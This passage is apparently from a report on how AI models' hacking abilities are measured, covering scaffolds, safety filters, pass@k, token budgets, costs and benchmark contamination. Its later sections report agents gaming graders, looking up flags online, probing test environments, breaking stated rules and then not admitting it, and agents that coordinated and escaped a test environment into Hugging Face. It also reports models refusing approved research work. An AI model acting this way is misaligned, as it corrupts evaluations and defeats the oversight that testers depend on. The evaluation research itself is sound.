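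Researchers also disagree about why runs usually fail. Shao and colleagues had an AI judge assign reasons to each failure, and the most common was a gap in the model's knowledge. Faults in the scaffold or test environment were among the rarest. In a 2026 conference talk, *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar reached almost the opposite conclusion about knowledge. He manually reviewed 54 failures from tests on web targets and found that in 46 the agent had attacked the right flaw but could not finish. One agent had worked out the whole attack but failed because of a wrongly formatted character. Another read the correct server name in a file, then sent its requests to the wrong server 24 times.

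The models, tasks and judges all differ between these two accounts, so both could be right. Koyalwar, who works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, says he cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or the run failed to bring it out. Two methods he tried gave answers that differed by a factor of about five. He therefore treats every success rate as a minimum.

### Refusals and safety filters

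A model can also fail because its training leads it to refuse the task, or because its maker's safety filter, a separate system that checks inputs or outputs, blocks the request. Refusals and filters are as much a part of the system under test as the debugger is, and they can affect the result more than everything else in it.

In ExploitGym, OpenAI's default filters cut GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to none. Wang and colleagues found that in 88.2% of cases, the filters blocked the agent before it used any tools. In the rest, the agent completed about four requests on average and was still exploring when the filters stopped it.

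Models can still refuse tasks when the filters are switched off. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even though Wang and colleagues used special-access programmes that lift the filters for approved research. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23. These refusals can't have changed the overall results much. If GPT-5.4 had solved every task it refused, its score would have risen from 6.0% to 10.0%, still behind GPT-5.5's 13.4%.

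The filtered and unfiltered scores are useful for different purposes. A museum that wants to know whether an ordinary customer could use GPT-5.5 to attack its badge program should look at the filtered score. A government deciding how tightly to control the model needs the unfiltered score, because filters can fail, someone may steal the model, and approved users work without the filters.

A filtered score of zero applies only to the default prompt. Wang and colleagues did not test how well the filters work against a user who tries to evade them. A company can also change its filters overnight without changing the model or its name. An unfiltered score stays valid longer because it depends less on the company's current policy.

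Because access is restricted, independent researchers may find it hardest to test the models whose scores matter most. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), about 40 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in May, while OpenAI reserved less restricted versions of its models for vetted defenders. Koyalwar tried to include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in his study, but they refused the work even after he completed Anthropic's verification.

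Some evaluators now label whether they tested an unfiltered model or the public version. One ranking by Vals AI, a testing company, lists "Claude Opus 5.5 (CVP)", where "CVP" probably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Without such a label, a reader could easily compare one company's unfiltered model with another's public version and think a gap caused by the companies' policies reflects the models' skill.

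### A common scaffold or the best one

Evaluators disagree about which scaffold to use. Lee and Brumley favour a common one, arguing that if every model gets the same prompt, tools and number of turns, any difference in the results comes from the model. When each model runs in its own company's tool, as in ExploitGym, a better score may only reflect a better tool.

ExploitGym provides two examples of such differences. GLM-5.1 had to run in Claude Code, a tool made by a competitor of its developer. Only Mythos Preview received additional instructions, which readers could easily miss because Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts.

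The argument for testing with the best available scaffold is that attackers are not limited to a standard one designed for fair comparison. They can add tools, rewrite prompts and keep whatever works. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* takes this approach and measures how five kinds of improvement affect an agent built on Qwen2.5, a model that anyone can download. Glazunov and Brand likewise argue that a model will never show its real ability in a test if it cannot form an idea, try it and revise it. On this view, Meta's 5% was a bad estimate of the danger even though every model was given the same test.

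For an estimate of danger, the second argument is better. On InterCode-CTF and CyberSecEval 2, common scaffolds understated models' ability by a wide margin, and improving them did not take unusual skill. Even a best-scaffold score is probably too low, because the evaluators stopped improving the scaffold at some point and an attacker could continue. Lee and Brumley describe the vendor's own tool as a practical ceiling for public models, but the number of flaws for which the leaderboard credits GPT-5.5 with code execution soon rose from one to two.

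A common scaffold is the better choice for ranking models, but it can still favor some of them. ExploitBench treats all the models alike in both its coached and uncoached arms, yet the two arms rank GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in opposite orders. Wang and colleagues also warn that one set of instructions may happen to suit one model. Comparing models using the best scaffold for each is also biased, because a company will usually put more work into its own model than into a rival's.

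Running each model in at least two scaffolds helps with both problems because it shows how much a model's score changes when only the scaffold changes. GPT-5.5's count in the middle tier of ExploitBench ranged from 13 to 22 across the three arms, a spread of nine flaws. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 all scored within nine flaws of GPT-5.5 in the common scaffold, so the study gives no firm order for these four. Mythos Preview's 35 is well above GPT-5.5's range. Its lead in code execution is also much larger than nine flaws, with 18 compared with one for GPT-5.5 in GPT-5.5's best arm.

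In Koyalwar's study, the open models, which anyone can download, together solved 52 of 54 web targets, and Anthropic's models together solved 48. Changes to his scaffold had moved the results by more than this four-target gap, so he declined to say which group was better.

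## Check attempts, time and money

The number of attempts allowed can make two models look different or identical. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, Axios reported. The models' success rates per attempt were therefore 30% and 20%, but both score 100% if one success in ten attempts is enough to pass.

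### How pass@k works

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to run each task k times and check whether any run succeeded, but that gives only a yes or no per task. Researchers get a steadier estimate by running each task more often and using this formula:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

n is the number of runs on the task, c is the number that succeeded, and k is the number of attempts the score allows, which can't be more than n. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. The bottom of the fraction counts every group of k runs, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n all failed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

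Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, so n is 10 and c is 3. Of the 252 possible groups of five runs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

| Attempts allowed | Mythos Preview (3 of 10) | GPT-5.5 (2 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 53% | 38% |
| 5 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repeats of the whole experiment. The obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, gives estimates that are too low on average, and would give Mythos Preview 83% for five attempts.

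Neither method removes the effect of chance. The 95% Wilson interval is 11 to 60% for 3 successes in 10 and 6 to 51% for 2 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the runs don't show which model is better at this attack.

### GPT-4's 40% and 87%

In the 2024 study of 15 known flaws, GPT-4 succeeded in 40% of single attempts and exploited 87% of the flaws at least once in five attempts. If its chance of success had been 40% per attempt on every flaw, all five attempts would have failed for 8% of flaws (0.6⁵), and it would have scored 92%.

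Extra attempts raise an agent's score less when its tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving one task and a 10% chance of solving another, for an average of 40%. Over five attempts, its chances of succeeding at least once rise to nearly 100% on the first task and 41% on the second, for an average of only 70%. The easy task needs few of the extra attempts, and the hard one usually needs more than five. An agent that always solved the same 40% of its tasks and never solved the rest would score 40% however often it tried.

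GPT-4 failed every attempt on two of the 15 flaws. The difference between 92% and 87% is less than one flaw and could easily be luck. The two failures seem to have been caused by a menu that the agent could not navigate and a description in Chinese, which is better evidence that some flaws were harder than others. A sixth attempt would probably have run into the same problems.

A reader therefore can't convert a pass@5 score into a single-attempt score, or the reverse, without the results for each task.

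### Attempts in current reports

Epoch AI had to deal with several scoring conventions when it combined cyber benchmarks into one index. The last column below shows what an imaginary agent with a 20% chance of success on every task would score under each convention.

| Test | Convention | Score at a 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF suite and cyber ranges | pass@1 | 20% |
| ExploitGym | pass@1 | 20% |
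| ExploitBench | Best of three | 49% |
| Anthropic's SCONE-Bench | pass@8 | 83% |
| OpenAI's CTF set | pass@12, from 16 runs | 93% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 97% |

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the conventions usually change scores less than this. They can also differ within one company. OpenAI reports pass@1 on CVE-Bench but uses a different convention for CTFs, so the same model's scores on the two aren't directly comparable.

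OpenAI's description of its CTF score is also ambiguous. OpenAI records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one run. Under the standard formula, a puzzle solved once in 16 runs scores 75%. If OpenAI instead picks the 12 most favourable runs, the same puzzle scores 100%, and the measure is effectively pass@16.

Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench credits a model with a step if it managed that step in any of three runs. By that count, Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws, or 44%. It typically succeeded in two of the three runs on these flaws. If two is also the average, it succeeded in about 29% of single runs. Its ExploitBench score would then exceed its single-attempt score on ExploitGym by about 12 percentage points instead of 26.

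"One attempt" can also include many tries. ExploitBench, for example, allows unlimited submissions. AISI's agents learn whether they have completed the task and can continue if they haven't. A pass@1 score from either test therefore measures one long session in which the agent can correct its mistakes.

### When an attacker can try again

Someone attacking the museum's badge program could install a copy at home and try a hundred exploits without the museum noticing. A score that allows many attempts fits this case because the attacker can discard the failures and use only the exploit that worked. The attacker can also easily tell which one worked, because an exploit either runs their code or doesn't.

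Retrying is riskier when moving from the visitor terminal to the payroll server, because a few wrong passwords may lock an account and one careless command may alert the security team. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* calls such a target "stateful", because it keeps the effects of earlier actions, and sets k, the number of attempts, to 1. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* similarly distinguishes searching for an exploit offline from acting in a live network, where one wrong action can end the operation.

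By this reasoning, pass@16 is a poor guide to the risk for any one company, because an attacker can't reset a real network between attempts as OpenAI can reset its simulated ones. But an attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can try many, and the useful number is then the single-attempt success rate multiplied by the number of similar targets.

The choice of k, the number of attempts allowed, can change which model scores higher. *Dynamic Risk Assessments* describes training Qwen2.5 on 33 of its own successful runs. With one attempt at the puzzles used for training, the version trained for ten passes over this data did better than the version trained for five. Over many attempts it did worse, because its solutions had become less varied.

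Switching models between attempts also adds variety. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 successes in common. An attacker using both would have had 186 successes, compared with 157 using Mythos Preview alone.

### Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost

Every test has to stop an agent at some point, and each kind of limit is hard on a different kind of model.

| Limit | Example | Models it penalises |
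|---|---|---|
| Tokens | AISI, 50 million per CTF run | Those that reason at length or carry a long history |
| Turns | ExploitBench, 300 | Those that work in many small steps |
| Time | ExploitGym, two hours | Those that respond slowly |
| Cost | *Dynamic Risk Assessments*, about $36 of computing | Those with high prices |

Lee and Brumley set their limit in turns because they consider a turn the same unit of effort for every model. But the amount of text their models wrote per turn varied about threefold, so a model that reasons at length can do more reasoning in 300 turns. The limit probably mattered little, since failing runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left.

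They object to time limits because a model may be slow only because its provider is busy or limits the rate of requests. They cite an eightfold spread in turns between models in ExploitGym as evidence. Much of that spread arises because Opus 4.7 usually gave up early, averaging only 54 calls per task. Calls per minute varied about 2.6-fold, from 2.1 for GLM-5.1 to 5.4 for GPT-5.5, with Mythos Preview at about half GPT-5.5's rate. GLM-5.1's slow rate was still a real handicap, since it used 118 of its 120 minutes on average.

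A fixed budget buys a different amount of model use whenever a company changes its prices. Prices also differed about tenfold between the models in ExploitBench. Costs depend on the technical setup too. Lee and Brumley halved theirs without changing the scores by connecting directly to each provider, which let them reuse stored input at a discount.

Token limits are comparable only if they count the same kinds of tokens. Input tokens add up quickly because the scaffold resends the record of the run on every turn. GPT-4's average run in 2024 used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. A limit on output alone would have allowed about 200 times as much work as the same limit on the total.

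### ExploitGym after two hours

When Wang and colleagues ran ExploitGym with a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. They then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 six hours per task and counted the successes as time passed.

Opus 4.6 reached roughly 15 successes within the first 30 minutes and gained almost nothing afterwards. Mythos Preview gained quickly during the first hour and was still adding successes well after the second hour.

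The measured gap between the two models therefore depends on the time limit. In the two-hour experiment it was 157 to 15. A 30-minute limit would have changed Opus 4.6's result little, but many of Mythos Preview's successful runs would have counted as failures, because they took 55 minutes on average. The gap was wider at six hours than at two.

The longer runs also increased the number of tasks solved by at least one model from 190, as implied by the two-hour counts, to 239. Some of the additional 49 may be due to luck, because a fresh run is also a second attempt.

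This experiment doesn't show whether more time would help GPT-5.5 catch up. Wang and colleagues left it out of the six-hour runs because of the expense, even though it had hit the two-hour limit more often than Mythos Preview.

### From 10 million to 100 million tokens

AISI and Irregular tested whether the usual token and turn limits understated models' hacking ability. Each ran private hacking tasks with a much larger budget, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards gained more from the larger budgets than older models did.

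AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's score. In its illustration, a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about five points. Each further five points therefore takes about as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined the pattern in more detail for AISI. They tested ten models on 71 CTF tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at that limit. However, they counted a model as still improving if it gained as little as about 0.3 percentage points between 25 million and 50 million tokens.

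They also had five models attempt The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. The Mythos Preview result seems to contradict AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model kept improving up to 100 million tokens. The results probably differ because AISI tested two versions of the model. The earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, while McFadyen and colleagues used the later, stronger version, which had less room to improve.

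AISI's published charts combine results from different token budgets. On The Last Ones, AISI stopped GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens but let newer models continue to 100 million. Epoch AI kept GPT-4o's result because the model had clearly levelled off well before its limit, but otherwise used only the 100-million-token results. In the CTF suite, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers and 50 million on the two harder ones.

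A large token budget can go to one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on tasks outside hacking, the closest being TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. With 10 million tokens, the models solved 66% of its tasks on average in a single run and 72% when ten runs shared the tokens. At smaller budgets the single run was better, because a tenth of the tokens was too few to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Opus 4.6 did worse when it was split. If the same is true of hacking tasks, tests that give new models many short attempts will increasingly understate their ability.

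### Time horizons

Some researchers express ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Length is the time the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method for programming. Researchers time people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of the model's success against human time, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

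The most detailed hacking estimates come from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2 million tokens per task. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

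The three-hour figure depends heavily on the token budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. But according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unofficial summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt as well as a bigger budget, and its score could only go up. On a task with a 50% chance of success, a second attempt after a failure raises the overall chance to 75%, even with the same token budget per attempt. The 10.5-hour figure therefore probably overstates the effect of the budget, although AISI also found that larger budgets lengthen horizons.

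The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, across 211 programming tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the time a person needs for a task predicted the number of tokens an agent uses. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a strong model's horizon.

AISI's own estimate uses a stricter standard of 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did considerably better than the faster trend predicted.

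Horizons from different studies can't form a single trend line. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reported a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, when the two models in Lyptus's three-hour estimate came out. Most of the remaining tenfold difference must come from how the studies measured horizons. Peters gave models one attempt per task, and he lists both this and his method of estimating human times as limitations.

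A task's measured length also depends on who is timed, because experts finish the same task faster. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used times from the top 1% of human teams in a competition with 8,129 teams. Using slower teams would have made every task look longer and given the AI agents a longer horizon for the same performance.

### What a success costs

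Fang and colleagues calculated that an average GPT-4 run cost $3.52, nearly all of it for input tokens. Since 40% of runs succeeded, the average cost per success was $8.80. They put the cost of a human expert at $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. The $8.80 covers only the model, not the time the researchers spent checking by hand whether each exploit had worked. It is also an average over all 15 flaws, including two that GPT-4 never exploited and might not have exploited however much was spent on more runs.

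Reports often give the average cost of a successful run, which leaves out the money spent on failures. The last column of this table includes that money. It shows each model's average cost per ExploitGym task, multiplied by the 898 tasks and divided by the model's number of successes.

| Model | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
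| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-5.5's successful runs are the most expensive, but its cost per success is the lowest because it fails less often. The figures for GLM-5.1 are rough because it succeeded only four times. All the figures include money spent on flaws that may be impossible to exploit and that an experienced attacker might have skipped.

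Cost per success also depends on when runs stop. AISI and Irregular found that it is high for very short runs, which rarely succeed, falls as runs get longer, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that won't succeed. An attacker trying to save money could sensibly stop at the lowest point, but an evaluator who stops there will miss the hardest tasks a model can do. In the QuickJS experiments, GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens for the hardest exploit, well over the usual limit of 30 million. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents working in parallel.

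Cheap improvements can raise a weak model's score considerably. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments*, Qwen2.5 solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles in one attempt. Less than $36 of computing raised that score by more than 40%, to above 81%. The most effective method was to have the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure and try again. Part of the gain comes from the retries, because the improved score allows several attempts and the original allowed one. An attacker who is locked out after one failure could use neither the retries nor the rewritten instructions. They would have to improve the agent beforehand, by training it or redesigning its scaffold on practice puzzles, which usually takes more computing.

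## Check whether the answers had leaked

In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published an audit of 22 models on 23 puzzles from Cybench. The models recovered the flag in 41.5% of all runs, but they did so without any sign of cheating in only 26.1% of all runs. In the other successful runs, the agent had looked for a published solution or searched the test environment for the flag.

### Memory, lookup and a fooled grader

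Suppose a test hides a flag in the museum's visitor records, and the agent has to exploit the badge program's missing length check to reach it. In training contamination, the model read a solution to the test during training and may remember the flag or the method. In solution leakage, the agent finds the answer during the test, perhaps on a website or in a file that the testers left within its reach. In grader gaming, the agent passes without needing the answer. For example, if the automatic scorer only checks whether the badge program has stopped working, the agent can overload the program instead of exploiting the flaw.

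| Problem | Test for it |
|---|---|
| Training contamination | Compare scores on old tasks with scores on tasks newer than the model, or on rewritten versions of the old tasks |
| Solution leakage | Find where the flag first appears in the record of the run, and what the agent did before that |
| Grader gaming | Check that the agent used a real weakness in the target, then repair the scorer and run the test again |

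Preventing one kind of leak often does nothing to prevent the others. Cutting off the internet stops most lookups, but the model may still recall solutions it saw in training. It can't have memorized the solution to a new task, but an agent with web access can still find that solution once somebody has published it.

Sources also use different names for these leaks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls a leak during the test "solution contamination", which is easy to confuse with contamination of the training data.

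CAISI counts a lookup as cheating only if the information would not be available in the situation the test imitates. By that rule, looking up a flag from an old competition is always cheating, but looking up a public exploit for a known flaw, like those Rohlf found for the 2024 GPT-4 study, often is not. AISI leaves internet access on in its hacking tests because a capable human attacker would have it, so it has to separate legitimate research from cheating afterwards.

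### Old puzzles and live contests

The most direct test for contamination uses puzzles that did not exist when the model was trained. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) entered agents in five live online CTF contests during 2025, before anyone had published solutions. It tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. All the agents shared one team account, and software between them and the contest hid each agent's progress from the others.

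The researchers also ran the same six combinations on 180 puzzles from the NYU set, which reuses contests from 2017 to 2023. Each agent had three attempts per puzzle and about $3 per attempt. The average score was 14.4% on the reused puzzles and 6.3% in the live contests. Every combination scored at least twice as high on the reused puzzles.

Contamination could explain this gap, because all three models were trained on data from after 2023 and many of the old puzzles have public solutions. But the live puzzles may also have been harder. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that CTFtime, a website that lists contests, assigns to each event. The weights were broadly similar, but they apply to whole events rather than individual puzzles. One of the live contests, SekaiCTF, belongs to a series that also supplied puzzles to the professional-level Cybench, while the NYU puzzles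 are university-level. Lee and colleagues write that they can't separate the two causes.

They avoided the difficulty problem in one experiment by using the same puzzles twice. They told D-CIPHER agents to rely on their own reasoning and not to use any trained knowledge of the puzzle. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360 (13.6% to 9.7%).

The same two combinations averaged 5.4% in the live contests, so the instruction removed a little under half of the gap. This is weak evidence about memory, because an instruction can't make a model forget what it has learned, and telling it to rely on reasoning may reduce its use of general security knowledge. The difference of 14 successes could also be partly luck.

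The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on OpenAI's newer set of V8 flaws, which may be harder to exploit. In either study, timing human experts on the old and new tasks would help to show how much of the difference in scores comes from difficulty and how much from memorized answers.

The three models in *CTFusion* ranked in the same order on old and live puzzles. If memory raised the scores on the old puzzles, it seems to have helped all three models by a similar proportion. Scores on the old puzzles could then still put these models in the right order, even if every score was twice what it should have been.

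### Rewritten puzzles

A second way to look for contamination is to change a puzzle's appearance while keeping its solution. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, 2026) introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that does this for puzzles written in Python. It can rename everything in the program, add meaningless comments, or insert code that has no effect. It can also run the program through an obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read. After each change, Evolve-CTF runs the known solution to confirm it still works.

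The researchers took two puzzles from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF and made 23 new versions of each. They ran each of 13 model configurations five times on every version, so each row below averages 1,040 runs. The last row gives the range across all the versions that went through the obfuscator.

| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names throughout | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
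| Added loops | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% |
| The same, with new names | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation | 23 to 29% |

If the models had been recalling solutions tied to a puzzle's exact text, changing the names should have lowered their scores. The scores hardly changed, so the models were not relying on that kind of memory.

The experiment can't detect other kinds of leak. A rewritten program behaves as before, so its flag is probably unchanged, and a model that had memorized the flag could still submit it. A model might also have memorized the method, which is the same in every version.

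The drops in the bottom rows of the table are not good evidence of contamination either, because the heavily changed versions are harder even for a model that has never seen the original. Honarvar and colleagues found that models made many more tool calls on these versions and had to search for the relevant code or try to undo the obfuscation.

The original puzzles were also very easy for these models, so memorized answers could explain little of their success. Three of the InterCode puzzles only require the agent to run the supplied program, and nearly every model solved nearly every version of them. Rewriting puzzles near the limit of a model's ability would be more informative, because remembering the answer could then determine whether the model succeeds.

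### The US government's log review

To measure leakage and gaming, evaluators have to read what the agents did. In late 2025 CAISI used a language model to search the logs of its own past tests and had people confirm each successful case of cheating.

On Cybench, CAISI found four cases of a model using an online solution, sometimes copying the flag directly from the page. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved its predecessor, o3. CAISI found no such cases for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4 and several DeepSeek models. It had also discovered that one puzzle's flag was in a settings file that the agents could open, so answers can leak even without internet access.

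On CVE-Bench, several models, including Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o, gamed tasks by producing the required effect on the target without using the assigned flaw. The review covered 15 tasks from CAISI's private version of the benchmark, which includes some of CAISI's own tasks. In one task, the agent was meant to send a specially designed request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent so much data that the server stopped responding.

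This resembles the unintended routes in ExploitGym, except that those agents broke in through another real flaw, which takes skill. GPT-4o had only overloaded a server, which requires no knowledge of the software. A museum whose website went down would care about either, but only the break-ins are evidence that a model can write exploits.

Far more attempts failed than succeeded. All 14 models in one part of the review tried to guess at least one Cybench flag from the wording of the puzzle, and none guessed correctly. On Cybench and CVE-Bench, some agents removed the protections from their own copy of the target's code, which had no effect on the real target. Attempts like these don't raise the score, but they use up the agent's time and would add to any estimate that counts attempts.

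CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, so the models and the number of runs varied between benchmarks. It warns that its search may have missed cases.

### Repairs to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench reports similar faults in its public version. In a trial run, an agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that seemed too complex for it. The task was to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The scorer only checked whether the server had received a request, so the agent passed by contacting the server directly.

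In version 2.0, Zhu and colleagues changed the server so that it accepts requests only from the web application. The change affects three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%. A second fix affects nine tasks that require the agent to extract information from a database. The old scorer searched the database's log for a particular kind of command, which could appear there even if the database never ran it. The new scorer requires the agent to produce the information. This lowered success rates by up to 32.5%.

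These percentages must be relative falls or apply to a subset of tasks, because three of the 40 tasks are worth only 7.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and nine are worth 22.5. Subtracting 32.5 points from an old CVE-Bench score would overcorrect it, but GPT-5.3-Codex's 90% comes from the version before these repairs and may include some false successes.

Version 2.0 also removes one source of contamination. The first version used fixed secret strings, which could end up in the training data of later models. The new version generates new strings each time it starts, so a model can no longer pass by repeating a memorized string, though it may still reproduce an attack from its training data.

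Designers can also search for such loopholes before they publish a benchmark. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which coding agents look for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They tried it on ten well-known agent benchmarks and could reach nearly perfect scores on most.

### Cybench with a search tool

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an audit by Dreadnode, is the largest study of cheating on Cybench. It tested 22 models on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty, which strong models can sometimes solve. All the models used the same scaffold, with a command line, a web search tool and tools for reading web pages. Each run could last up to 30 minutes. Every model attempted every puzzle three times, each time under a different instruction about cheating, for a total of 1,518 runs.

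The researchers counted it as cheating to search the web for a solution or flag, but not for general information about a technique. They also counted probing the test environment for the flag or the evaluator's own files.

A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of every run. When the researchers checked several hundred records themselves, they found that the judge often missed clues in runs of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious patterns, had the judge reconsider any run where the two disagreed, and settled the remaining cases by hand.

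In the 506 runs with no instruction about cheating, agents passed 210 times. Of these passes, 132 were clean and 78 involved cheating. Agents also tried to cheat in 89 runs that failed. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was the only model that never tried to cheat, and it passed no puzzles.

The effect on individual models varied a great deal.

| Model, with no instruction about cheating | Passes out of 23 | Clean passes |
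|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 |

Opus 4.8 passed as many puzzles as GPT-5.5 but had about half as many clean passes. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles and solved only two cleanly, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold.

However, a model that cheated on a puzzle might still have been able to solve it. An agent that finds the solution online has no reason to keep working on its own. The 26.1% therefore understates what the models could do, and the 41.5% overstates it. The runs with instructions give a better idea of the true figure.

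Evaluators of programming ability have the same problem. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, got one result of 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and another far above 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The results probably differ because one counts cheated tasks as failures and the other counts them as successes.

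### Instructions not to cheat

In the second set of runs, the prompt told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. In the third, it listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with a cheating attempt | All passes | Clean passes | Share of passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% |
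| Rule against cheating | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% |
| Detailed rule and warning | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% |

The second row leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, because it ended most of its runs without doing anything.

With either instruction, agents solved more puzzles cleanly. Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20 under the plain rule, and GPT-5.4 went from two to nine. Most of the puzzles these two models had cheated on were apparently within their ability. If 34 to 36% is a fair estimate of what all the models could score without cheating, cheating had raised the average score by about six or seven percentage points, less than half of the 15-point gap between passes and clean passes.

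The differences for single models are less reliable than the averages. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four puzzles out of 23. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kouremetis (2026) wrote that the instructions backfired on four models, but the paper treats those increases as noise.

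The instructions worked better against web searches than against other shortcuts. Runs with a web lookup fell from 161 with no instruction to 25 under the detailed rule, but runs in which the agent probed the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not probed it before began to. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Eight models still got at least one pass by cheating.

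Testers therefore can't rely on instructions alone, and an agent that escapes its test environment can do real damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking evaluation broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the agents had communicated and worked together before the attack.

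Faults in a test can also encourage cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI reads the records behind its published scores by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in those scores.

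### Tracing each flag to its source

An agent can also recover a flag without cheating or exploiting anything. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined how six leading models had obtained each flag in 1,435 attempts at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks: Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training company Hack The Box.

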